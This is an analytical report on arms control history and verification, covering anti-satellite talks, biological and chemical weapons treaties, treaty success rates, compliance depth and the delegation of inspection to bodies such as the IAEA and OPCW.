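Satellites and spacecraft went from being among the easiest technologies to limit by treaty to being among the hardest. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and reserved the Moon for peaceful purposes. It had no provisions for verification. Each satellite at the time did one job, which observers could often work out from its orbit. Spy satellites, for example, tended to fly over the poles so that the whole Earth turned beneath them. A 1966 American report concluded that a programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult to conceal". In 1969 an American analyst showed that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify a Soviet satellite's type from public information.

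The treaty was also easy to keep. Neither side had much reason to cheat, because missiles could deliver a warhead more cheaply than satellites could. Washington had another reason to leave out inspections, because demanding them might have given Moscow grounds to ask to inspect American spy satellites before launch.

During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another, which meant that a craft designed to repair satellites could also wreck them. Some Soviet analysts feared that the American Space Shuttle might drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow, and the Reagan administration suspected that Soviet docking missions could serve as cover for practising attacks. Peaceful and hostile uses had become harder to distinguish just as satellites were becoming more integrated into military and commercial activity. Armed forces had begun to use them for navigation and targeting,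 and companies were using them for shipping and surveying.

The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to confirm that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because many systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspecting American space systems might create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secrets. In the last round, American officials stressed the importance of on-site inspection but would not accept the security risks of admitting inspectors to their own sites.

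The best evidence that technology mattered here is that the same governments reached agreements on missiles but not on space, a difference that bad relations can't explain. In June 1979, with the anti-satellite talks stalled, they signed SALT II, though the United States never ratified it. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which included elaborate inspections, and then failed again to agree on space.

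Mixed motives might have influenced what American officials said about verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons. War on the Rocks reports that during the Cold War some officials wanted to keep space safe for reconnaissance, while others wanted to be able to shoot down Soviet satellites. An administration that wants a weapon has good reason to emphasise how hard a ban would be to verify, so the Reagan administration's 1984 report deserves some suspicion. The records from the Carter years are more convincing, because Carter sought a verifiable ban and his senior officials still concluded in private that verifying one would be "extremely difficult".

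The superpowers did agree on a rule about behaviour. The SALT treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's means of verification. Many read this as protecting spy satellites from attack, though both sides could still own anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour for other technologies in the dead zone, because an attack is easier to observe than a hidden capability. But under such rules, states can respond only after the damage is done.

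Limiting space weapons has probably become harder since then. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) describes how cheaper launches have let SpaceX operate thousands of satellites, and how Ukrainian soldiers use satellite internet to direct artillery and fly drones. In 2018 a British project tested a harpoon and a net for catching space debris, either of which could also disable a working satellite. Russia is reportedly experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite, which would violate the 1967 ban if it were put into orbit.

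### Biotechnology, chemicals and the same grades

Biotechnology has had low distinguishability throughout. Vaynman and Volpe also rate its integration as low from 1915 to 1953, because armies kept germ weapons in small secret programmes and industry had only a few uses for the science. They predict a narrow limit for this combination, and the Geneva Protocol fits that prediction because it banned only the use of biological weapons.

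Vaynman and Volpe move biotechnology into the dead zone starting in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA and laid the basis for a large civilian industry. Offensive germ weapons remained a niche within the armed forces, but inspectors looking for them would now have to enter drug companies and research laboratories. The other technologies in the dead zone are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 and space systems since 1970. The BWC is the only agreement they find in the dead zone. They consider it flawed because it had no verification measures and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that others struggled to detect, and they suggest that having no treaty might have been better.

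They explain the BWC's existence mainly by politics. The United States had already decided to end its own programme, saw little military value in the weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. It might have refused the treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions better. They therefore rate the case as only moderate support for their argument.

The 1953 date causes a further problem. By their own account, civilian uses of biotechnology multiplied only after 1973, when a new technique let scientists splice genes, and American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. When governments negotiated the BWC between 1968 and 1971, most of the commercial secrets that supposedly ruled out inspections did not yet exist.

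If the second period began in 1973 instead, the BWC would fall in the same cell as the Geneva Protocol, where the theory predicts either narrow limits or intrusive inspections. The BWC has neither, so it would still be an exception. The theory better explains the later attempts to add verification, when biotechnology companies had more to protect and opposed inspections.

Chemical technology has the same grades as biotechnology after 1953: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put it in the cell where detection is difficult but solvable, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. They chose the cell by asking whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each negotiation. Armies had kept poison gas in specialised units with a narrow range of tasks, so inspecting them would expose few other military secrets.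 Chemical companies worried about their own secrets, but by the 1990s the industry was mature, had relatively little left to hide and was already subject to government inspections in many countries. Its representatives helped write rules that protected confidential information.

This account of why the two treaties differ is plausible, but it depends on facts that the integration grade doesn't capture. The chemical industry makes more than 70,000 substances and sells $3–4 trillion of products a year, so it is hardly less pervasive than biotechnology. Inspections seem to have been acceptable because the industry's secrets were old and its factories already had visitors. No one could have predicted from the grades alone which of the two treaties would get inspectors.

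### Problems with the method

Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies and judged how well each outcome fitted their own theory. They published a codebook and long case studies, so readers can check their reasoning, but some of the ratings are generous. They count both the nuclear treaty, which states signed with inspections, and the 1964 freeze, which collapsed over inspections, as strong support for the same prediction, which makes that prediction hard to prove wrong.

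The cells also contain few cases. The easiest one has only rockets and space systems, and the evidence for both comes mainly from the same two superpowers. One of the five episodes in the dead zone is motor vehicles. The dataset records no agreement on them and, unlike for cyber weapons, drones and space systems, no sign that states considered one. Governments may never have wanted a treaty on motor vehicles. Without that episode and the disputed BWC, the case for a dead zone rests on three technologies, two of them recent.

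Vaynman and Volpe deliberately judge technology apart from politics, assuming that everything else is equal, which is rarely true. In a later book, Vaynman explains agreements by political upheaval and the uncertainty it creates. Both explanations can hold if technology determines which limits states could check and politics determines when they try to agree on them. But few comparisons in the dataset hold politics roughly constant, as the one between missiles and anti-satellite weapons in 1979 does.

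Better monitoring could in principle move a technology out of the dead zone. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines small satellites and AI as monitoring tools and finds that they don't always make agreements easier, because the extra information can also expose secrets.

The dataset also leaves out anything that cannot be a weapon or a weapon platform by itself, such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. Vaynman and Volpe quickly graded 12 of these excluded technologies and rated ten as hard to distinguish and widely used. Including them would have filled the dead zone with cases that have no treaty and made the theory look stronger. They reasonably left them out because states have little to gain from limiting something like electricity.

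The exclusion has a drawback, however, because controlling an ingredient is sometimes the best way to limit a weapon. Inspectors enforce the ban on new nuclear arsenals largely by tracking uranium and plutonium, and the dataset covers this only because it counts the production of bomb material as part of nuclear technology. It has no separate cases for testing whether states could control computer chips in the same way. Vaynman and Volpe still expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, even though AI mostly improves other weapons and their rule might exclude it.

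## How often have arms control treaties produced lasting restraint?

The success rate of arms control treaties depends on which agreements one counts and how one defines success. Of the fifteen well-known treaties in the table below, fourteen met a loose standard of success, but only two clearly met a strict one. Published counts vary for much the same reasons.

### What the existing counts measure

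Vaynman's count of about 225 agreements since 1713 is the broadest available, but it doesn't show how long they lasted. The agreements also vary so much, from permanent bans to demilitarised zones, that a single success rate would mean little.

The CNAS study lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and gives a verdict on how well each one worked. Three verdicts are "success unknown". Of the other 41 attempts, CNAS rates 14 (34%) as plain successes. Another 11 have a favourable verdict with a reservation, such as "generally successful, with some exceptions", and including them raises the success rate to 61%. Adding the four with partial or mixed success raises it to 71%.

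These percentages also depend on how CNAS divided its cases. Five agreements on nuclear arsenals, from SALT I to New START, share one entry, while the Outer Space Treaty has two. The cases rated successful without qualification include a Japanese shogunate's domestic control of firearms and superpower restraint on neutron bombs, which no treaty covered. CNAS counts an agreement as successful if it restrained states at all, even temporarily, so it rates the BWC "generally successful" despite the secret Soviet programme.

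The study's explanations are more useful than its totals. CNAS finds that complete bans have held better than rules about how a weapon may be used. Before both world wars, governments agreed to limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, then abandoned those limits once they were fighting. CNAS also concludes that an agreement's legal status had little effect on whether states kept it. Fear that an enemy would respond in kind and the weapon's military value mattered more. Most of the successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective.

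A statistical review of treaties in general, which Poirier and Hoffman published with colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, reached a bleaker result. According to their summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, treaties on trade and finance had consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 of these reported enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' interview with Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?*

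The result for security treaties is weak evidence against arms control. The 82 studies span six fields, an average of fewer than 14 per field, and Poirier and Hoffman say that many security treaties may not have been rigorously studied. They also included only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. To combine such different outcomes, they converted each estimated effect to a Z-statistic by dividing it by its standard error. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, but not how much a treaty changed what states did.

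They also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature associated with better results. These mechanisms allow a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The finding is a correlation, though, and governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

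### Measuring the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have studied the NPT more closely. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years, and that no country built nuclear weapons while the treaty and its inspections applied to it. This impressive record doesn't show how many members would have built a bomb without the treaty.

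A companion piece, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining the NPT and gains access to civilian nuclear technology. A government that wants the bomb may join under pressure from its allies and then find that inspections hinder its weapons work. Another may regret that an earlier government joined, but stay in because withdrawing would reveal its intentions. All three look the same in the data, and all three have reason to say that they never wanted the bomb. Of 13 statistical studies of the NPT's effect, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

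Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, based on its known characteristics. They then paired cases that were similar on this and other measures, with one country in the treaty and the other outside it. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

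The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when programmes began and ended. Because so few countries have built a bomb, reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the study's conclusion. But CSIS still thinks the NPT's effect may be impossible to identify, because countries did not join the treaty at random.

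The NPT probably did reduce proliferation, but by less than the sixfold gap suggests. Governments that had privately lost interest in the bomb were more likely to join, so part of the gap reflects restraint they would have shown without the treaty.

### Fifteen treaties

The table covers fifteen treaties, with their age counted from the year of signing. A treaty passes the loose test if most of its parties kept within the limit for at least ten years, including in wartime if the limit applied to war. It passes the strict test, for durable restraint, if the states that matter kept within the limit for at least twenty years and might otherwise have done what it forbids. "Disputed" means there is a reasonable case on both sides.

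| Treaty | Years | Did the leading powers keep to it? | Status in late 2026 | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas shells, 1899 | 16 | No, they used gas in the First World War | Broke down from 1915 | No | No |
| Hague declaration on expanding bullets, 1899 | 127 | Largely, on the battlefield | In force | Yes | Disputed |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 14 | Partly, several navies built over the limits | Expired in 1936 after Japan refused to renew it | Yes | No |
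| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 101 | Mostly, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia | In force | Yes | No |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 63 | The superpowers and Britain did, France and China never joined | In force | Yes | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 59 | Yes | In force | Yes | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 58 | Mostly | In force, North Korea left in 2003 | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 54 | No, the Soviet Union broke it | In force | Yes | No |
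| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 30 | Mostly, one Soviet radar broke it | Ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew | Yes | Disputed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 32 | Yes, until Russia tested banned missiles | Ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew | Yes | Disputed |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | 17 | Mostly, until Russia suspended it in 2007 | Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it | Yes | No |
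| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 33 | Mostly, but the United States accuses Russia of using gas in Ukraine | In force | Yes | Disputed |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | 31 | Yes | In force | Yes | Disputed |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 29 | The United States, Russia and China never joined | In force, five European members have left | Yes | No |
| New START, 2010 | 16 | Mostly, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | Expired in February 2026 | Yes | No |

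Fourteen of the fifteen cases (93%) pass the loose test, and two (13%) clearly pass the strict one. If all five disputed cases also pass the strict test, that rate rises to 47%.

The two clear successes are the test ban of 1963 and the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union were still exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in late 1962, but after the ban both tested only underground. The NPT probably kept some governments from building a bomb. Calling these treaties successes is still generous, because France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and four countries outside the NPT have nuclear weapons. If such gaps disqualify a treaty, the table contains no clear successes.

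The leading powers have kept the Outer Space Treaty, but it fails the strict test because they had little use for bombs in orbit. The protocol on blinding lasers is harder to judge. CNAS believes that such lasers would have military value and that many armed forces could build them, yet none has fielded them. But the ban is narrow and still allows lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger claim to having produced lasting restraint, because the United States and Russia destroyed very large declared stockpiles under it. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and the United States has accused Russia, one of the treaty's most important parties, of using them in Ukraine.

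This list is a selection of famous treaties, not a random sample, so the percentages don't estimate the odds for the next treaty. Adding three failures from the CNAS list (the submarine rules of the 1930s, the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities and the 1980 rules on landmines) would cut the loose rate from 93% to 78%. Adding the treaties that keep weapons off the seabed and out of Antarctica would raise it. The table also leaves out talks that collapsed before anyone signed, such as those on anti-satellite weapons, so it shows only what happens once governments have agreed on a text.

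### How the superpower treaties ended

All three two-party treaties in the table have ended, and each time at least one government was worried about a country outside the treaty. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty because of possible long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty years earlier by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but the treaty stayed in force through that dispute and after the Soviet Union dissolved.

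The INF Treaty ended because of both cheating and changed interests. In 2007 Russia began to complain that the treaty barred it from building missiles that China was free to build, and American strategists had similar worries about China. News that Russia had tested banned missiles came out in 2012, and in 2014 the United States formally accused it of violating the treaty. Both countries suspended the treaty early in 2019, and the United States withdrew later that year.

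New START limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It took effect in February 2011, and the two countries extended it once, in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the American specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported informal understanding that the two sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked.

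Those six months passed without a new treaty. Kommersant's source said in August that the two governments were not discussing the subject. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but such an agreement is still far short of a cap on warheads.

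CNAS suggests that two-party treaties worked in the Cold War largely because only two powers mattered. Poirier and Hoffman's review also found that treaties negotiated by small groups had larger effects. Small groups may well agree on more, but a two-party treaty ends when either party leaves. A treaty with well over a hundred members can survive a serious breach on paper, as the BWC survived the Soviet programme, so survival is a poor measure of whether a treaty restrained anyone.

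### Do states only sign easy treaties?

High compliance may be poor evidence of what treaties achieve. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states comply with most of their agreements, usually without much threat of punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, had argued that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, so governments need mediation, technical help and more transparency. Downs and colleagues disagreed, arguing that states seldom need punishing because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

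They compared the problem to judging school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, and fifteen in a district that hasn't cut them. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals waste money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

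Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of the music "depth of cooperation". A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty brings larger benefits but also a larger temptation to cheat. Suppose that a state gains b from the treaty in each period and could gain an extra g by cheating for one period. If the others respond by dropping the treaty for n periods, cheating doesn't pay as long as

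g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

where δ is again how much a state values the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.95, a punishment of two periods deters cheating if g is no more than about 1.85 times b. Ending the treaty forever deters it up to 19 times b.

Their example uses tariffs because trade barriers are easy to quantify. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to enforce a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, g grows faster than b, so the punishment has to get longer. Even the threat of permanent collapse can't support a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that are unwilling to threaten anything so severe will settle for smaller cuts and keep to them, so compliance will look excellent.

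The Cold War record partly fits this argument. The 1972 SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the existing level, when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, close to what both sides were already planning. The INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and the 1991 START agreement went much further, with START cutting warheads by about 40%. None of these provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues count them as possible exceptions but doubt that the treaties required as much restraint as they appear to, because the Soviet system was collapsing.

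Downs and colleagues' best example of a demanding treaty without enforcement is the Washington Naval Treaty, which suffered widespread cheating. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their declared size by about 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and was reluctant to respond to those it knew about. An excess of 20% is more than the trivial cheating that governments had expected when they decided to do without inspectors. Downs and colleagues also cite the giant Japanese battleship *Yamato*, but it didn't violate the treaty, which had expired before Japan began building the ship in 1937.

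Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, question the common view that states sign only treaties they already intend to keep. They also argue that cheating does less damage than people assume. The Soviet Union broke SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and it broke the ABM Treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Neither agreement collapsed as a result, and the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty and START while the disputes were still open. Syria's chemical attacks didn't lead other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to follow, and North Korea's departure from the NPT didn't lead many other states to seek nuclear weapons.

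These cases show that a treaty can survive some cheating, but they don't settle how much it required of its members. If most members never wanted chemical weapons, Syria's use of them gave the others no reason to leave. Egel and Vaynman answer the worry about punishment better by pointing out that states can build penalties into an agreement that stop short of ending it. The 2015 nuclear deal, for example, allowed other parties to restore sanctions if Iran broke its terms.

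The later statistics only partly support Downs and colleagues. They would have predicted Poirier and Hoffman's finding that enforcement helps. But they considered trade and European integration the clearest cases of penalties growing as treaties became deeper, whereas Poirier and Hoffman found that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. Perhaps countries can punish one another over trade informally, by raising their own tariffs, regardless of the treaty's terms.

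A treaty's depth can also change long after governments sign it. CNAS points out that many of the 122 countries that signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997 were probably giving up weapons they weren't using. States have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, keeping that promise became a much greater sacrifice for Russia's neighbours.

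Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the Ottawa Treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the rest of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text doesn't allow this. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's decision to leave above all to a changed view of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the fighting in Ukraine. Finland now plans to acquire a million landmines, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence.

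These five countries complied with the ban until they expected to need the weapon, which is close to what Downs and colleagues would predict. The treaty had no penalty to deter them. A government that wants to leave the NPT risks more, because expelling the inspectors would warn powerful rivals and might bring sanctions or an attack.

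## Does it matter whether states police a treaty themselves or delegate that to an institution?

Delegating the policing of a treaty to an institution helps states detect cheating, but has done much less to help them punish it. Inspectors from international agencies have uncovered weapons work that national intelligence services missed, and many governments believe them more readily than they would an accusation from Washington or Moscow. But hardly any arms control treaty lets an institution impose a serious penalty, so punishment still has to come mainly from other governments, acting on their own or through the UN Security Council.

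### Negotiated and delegated constraints

In a negotiated constraint, the parties define, interpret and police the limit themselves and must agree on any change. In a delegated constraint, they give an institution power to inspect, interpret, amend or judge. SALT I was almost entirely negotiated, while the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) delegates a great deal. Many treaties fall in between.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements by three properties that can vary independently. Obligation is how far the rules legally bind a state. Precision is how clearly they define what the state must do. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to carry out and interpret the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. American–Soviet arms control treaties rate high on obligation and precision but low on delegation.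 The World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property rate high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it did not legally bind them.

States can delegate to an institution to varying degrees. At the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' scale, the institution only gives states a place to negotiate. Further up, it monitors them confidentially, then monitors them and publishes the results, and at the top it issues binding regulations and enforces them. A parallel scale for disputes runs from political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts. Arms control treaties rarely come near the top of either scale.

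Precision can partly make up for a lack of delegation. In a country with strong courts, a legislature can require "due care" and leave judges to work out what that means. Most treaties have no such judge, so the states a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. This gave American and Soviet negotiators good reason to define launchers and missiles in detail. Where an institution exists, however, vague wording gives it more power. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) gives the example of the Security Council, which can act whenever it decides there is a "threat to the peace".

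Bradley and Kelley define delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to make decisions or take action. The body can be a staff of inspectors, a committee of some member governments or a meeting of all of them, and its decisions need not be binding. How much authority the states hand over depends on the legal effect of those decisions and on the body's independence. Governments can limit that independence by writing a narrow mandate, controlling staff and money, requiring unanimity or keeping withdrawal easy.

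Abbott and colleagues also count authority given to domestic courts and agencies as delegation. The CWC, for example, requires each party to have a national authority, which deals with the international inspectors on the government's behalf.

### Five powers, from inspecting to punishing

Bradley and Kelley list eight kinds of delegated authority and put monitoring and enforcement together, because both encourage compliance. For arms control it is better to separate them, since states are much more willing to delegate one than the other. An institution that polices a treaty can have up to five powers:

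- Collecting information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures uranium and plutonium, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants.
- Interpreting the rules. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that existing agreements allowed its inspectors to ask for access to places a state had not declared.
- Amending them. A change to the CWC's lists of chemicals binds every party if none objects, or if a two-thirds majority of the parties voting approves it after an objection. In 2019 the parties used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents.
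- Judging compliance. The IAEA's board can find by majority vote that a state has broken its inspection agreement.
- Punishing a violator. The IAEA's board can cut off technical help, and a conference of all the agency's members can suspend a state's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends it. The CWC's parties can suspend a member's rights under the treaty. Trade sanctions and military force remain with the Security Council and individual governments.

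In arms control, states delegate the power to collect information far more readily than the power to punish. This pattern varies somewhat across kinds of treaty. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, studied a large set of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that almost half delegated something. They most often delegated dispute settlement, frequently to an existing court or arbitration tribunal. Economic agreements probably explain much of this, because foreign investors want a tribunal that can hear their claims against a government, while no equivalent tribunal exists for complaints about missiles.

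Penalties are rarer in security agreements than in economic ones. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements and found formal punishment provisions in 46% of the economic ones but only 8 of the 47 on security, or 17%. Those 8 include the BWC and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons on the seabed, because both let a party complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Without those two, the figure is 6 of 47, or 13%. The count also includes punishments that the parties carry out themselves, so the share of security agreements that give an institution real power to punish is probably lower still.

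The text of the NPT contains no penalties, although cheating on it could be catastrophic for others. Koremenos thinks governments left them out on purpose. In her view, everyone understands that a violator may be punished, but the stronger states want to choose when and how severely. To look for the same pattern elsewhere, she built a statistical model that predicts which treaties should have penalties, based on factors such as how tempting it is to cheat. The model classified about 85% of the sample correctly and identified 14 treaties that lacked penalties despite being predicted to have them.

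Those 14 treaties tended to include countries that differed more in how democratic they were, on two of the three indices she tried. This fits the idea that governments want the freedom to go easier on states that resemble them. But half of the 14 are human rights treaties and only one is a security treaty, so the statistics provide little direct evidence about the NPT. The history of the superpowers' pressure on would-be nuclear states is better evidence for her explanation.

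States also need a reason to pay for inspectors when they already have spies and satellites. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, argue that the need for inspectors depends on who can see a violation. Anyone with the right instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so states can rely on their own monitoring. A company usually knows when a foreign regulation is keeping its products out, so states can rely on victims to report violations of a trade treaty. They call this a "fire alarm". Few people will come across a secret chemical weapons plant in ordinary life, so somebody has to look for it. They call regular inspection a "police patrol", and note that fires do not "run away or burn out without a trace", whereas criminals can flee or hide the evidence, which is why real police patrol.

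This argument explains why SALT I could work without an agency while the NPT and the CWC each have one. But it assumes that governments design treaties efficiently, in which case the BWC should also have inspectors, and it has none.

The three main designs divide the work as follows.

| Design | Who detects | Who decides | Who punishes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia | Each side's satellites and, from 1988, its own inspectors | Each government for itself, after talks in a joint commission | The other party | Commissions cleared up misunderstandings but could not settle the worst disputes |
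| NPT with the IAEA | IAEA inspectors, often with leads from governments | A board of 35 governments | Mainly the Security Council and individual states | The agency missed Iraq's secret programme, then caught North Korea in a false declaration |
| CWC with the OPCW | OPCW inspectors | A council of 41 governments and a conference of all parties | The conference can suspend rights, and states or the Security Council can do more | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, but Syria kept using chemical weapons |

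### Washington and Moscow police themselves

The American–Soviet treaties show that two governments can police a treaty themselves, even when it requires intrusive inspections. Under SALT I, each side relied on its own satellites. The INF Treaty added inspections on the ground, and the Americans who monitored the gate of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk worked for the American government.

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss what they found. It met in private in Geneva and could settle an issue only if both sides agreed. In 1973 the United States asked about what looked like extra missile silos in the Soviet Union. The Soviet side replied that they were launch-control centres, and further intelligence eventually convinced the Americans. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the Americans had put over their own silos during construction,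 which blocked the view from space. The United States made the shelters smaller and later stopped using them. Neither government had to admit wrongdoing in public.

The commission was much less useful when one side lied. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the Soviet border, where the ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking spacecraft. The commission had no neutral member who could examine the evidence and rule on it, so the two sides repeated their positions for years. The dispute was settled by American pressure and a change in Soviet leadership. The United States made removal of the radar a condition for a new strategic arms treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the radar was a violation.

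New START had its own commission and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia blocked them from resuming in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the commission that November. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. The United States then withheld much of its own data from Russia. The two governments were themselves responsible for detecting the breach, arguing about it and responding to it, so once Russia stopped taking part, nobody could do any of this on behalf of both.

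An agency might not have reopened Russian bases to inspection either. It could have kept a common record, reported to other countries and given each side somewhere to take its complaint. But this probably wouldn't have been worth much to two nuclear powers that already had excellent intelligence about each other and were unlikely to let outsiders decide a question about their nuclear forces.

Self-policing also works less well with many parties. In a treaty between two superpowers, the state with the most to lose from the other's cheating is usually the one watching for it. Most members of a treaty with nearly 200 parties have few satellites or spies, and would have to trust whatever the powerful members chose to show them.

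### The IAEA and nuclear material

The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign an inspection agreement with the IAEA, which was founded in 1957. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found that the agency has become a common model for proposals to oversee AI. A state declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check its accounts, take measurements and leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to notice in time if a state diverts roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

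If the inspectors find a serious problem, they report it through the agency's director general to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments. If the board finds that the state has broken its agreement, it reports this to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Governments therefore judge the evidence that international civil servants collect.

Before 1991 the agency mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors visit its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared material where it should be. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same complex that the inspectors did not visit. The agency could in theory ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so.

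American intelligence missed much of the programme too. Its scale became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June, a team acting partly on American intelligence tried to enter a military site near Fallujah. Soldiers kept them out and fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with equipment for enriching uranium.

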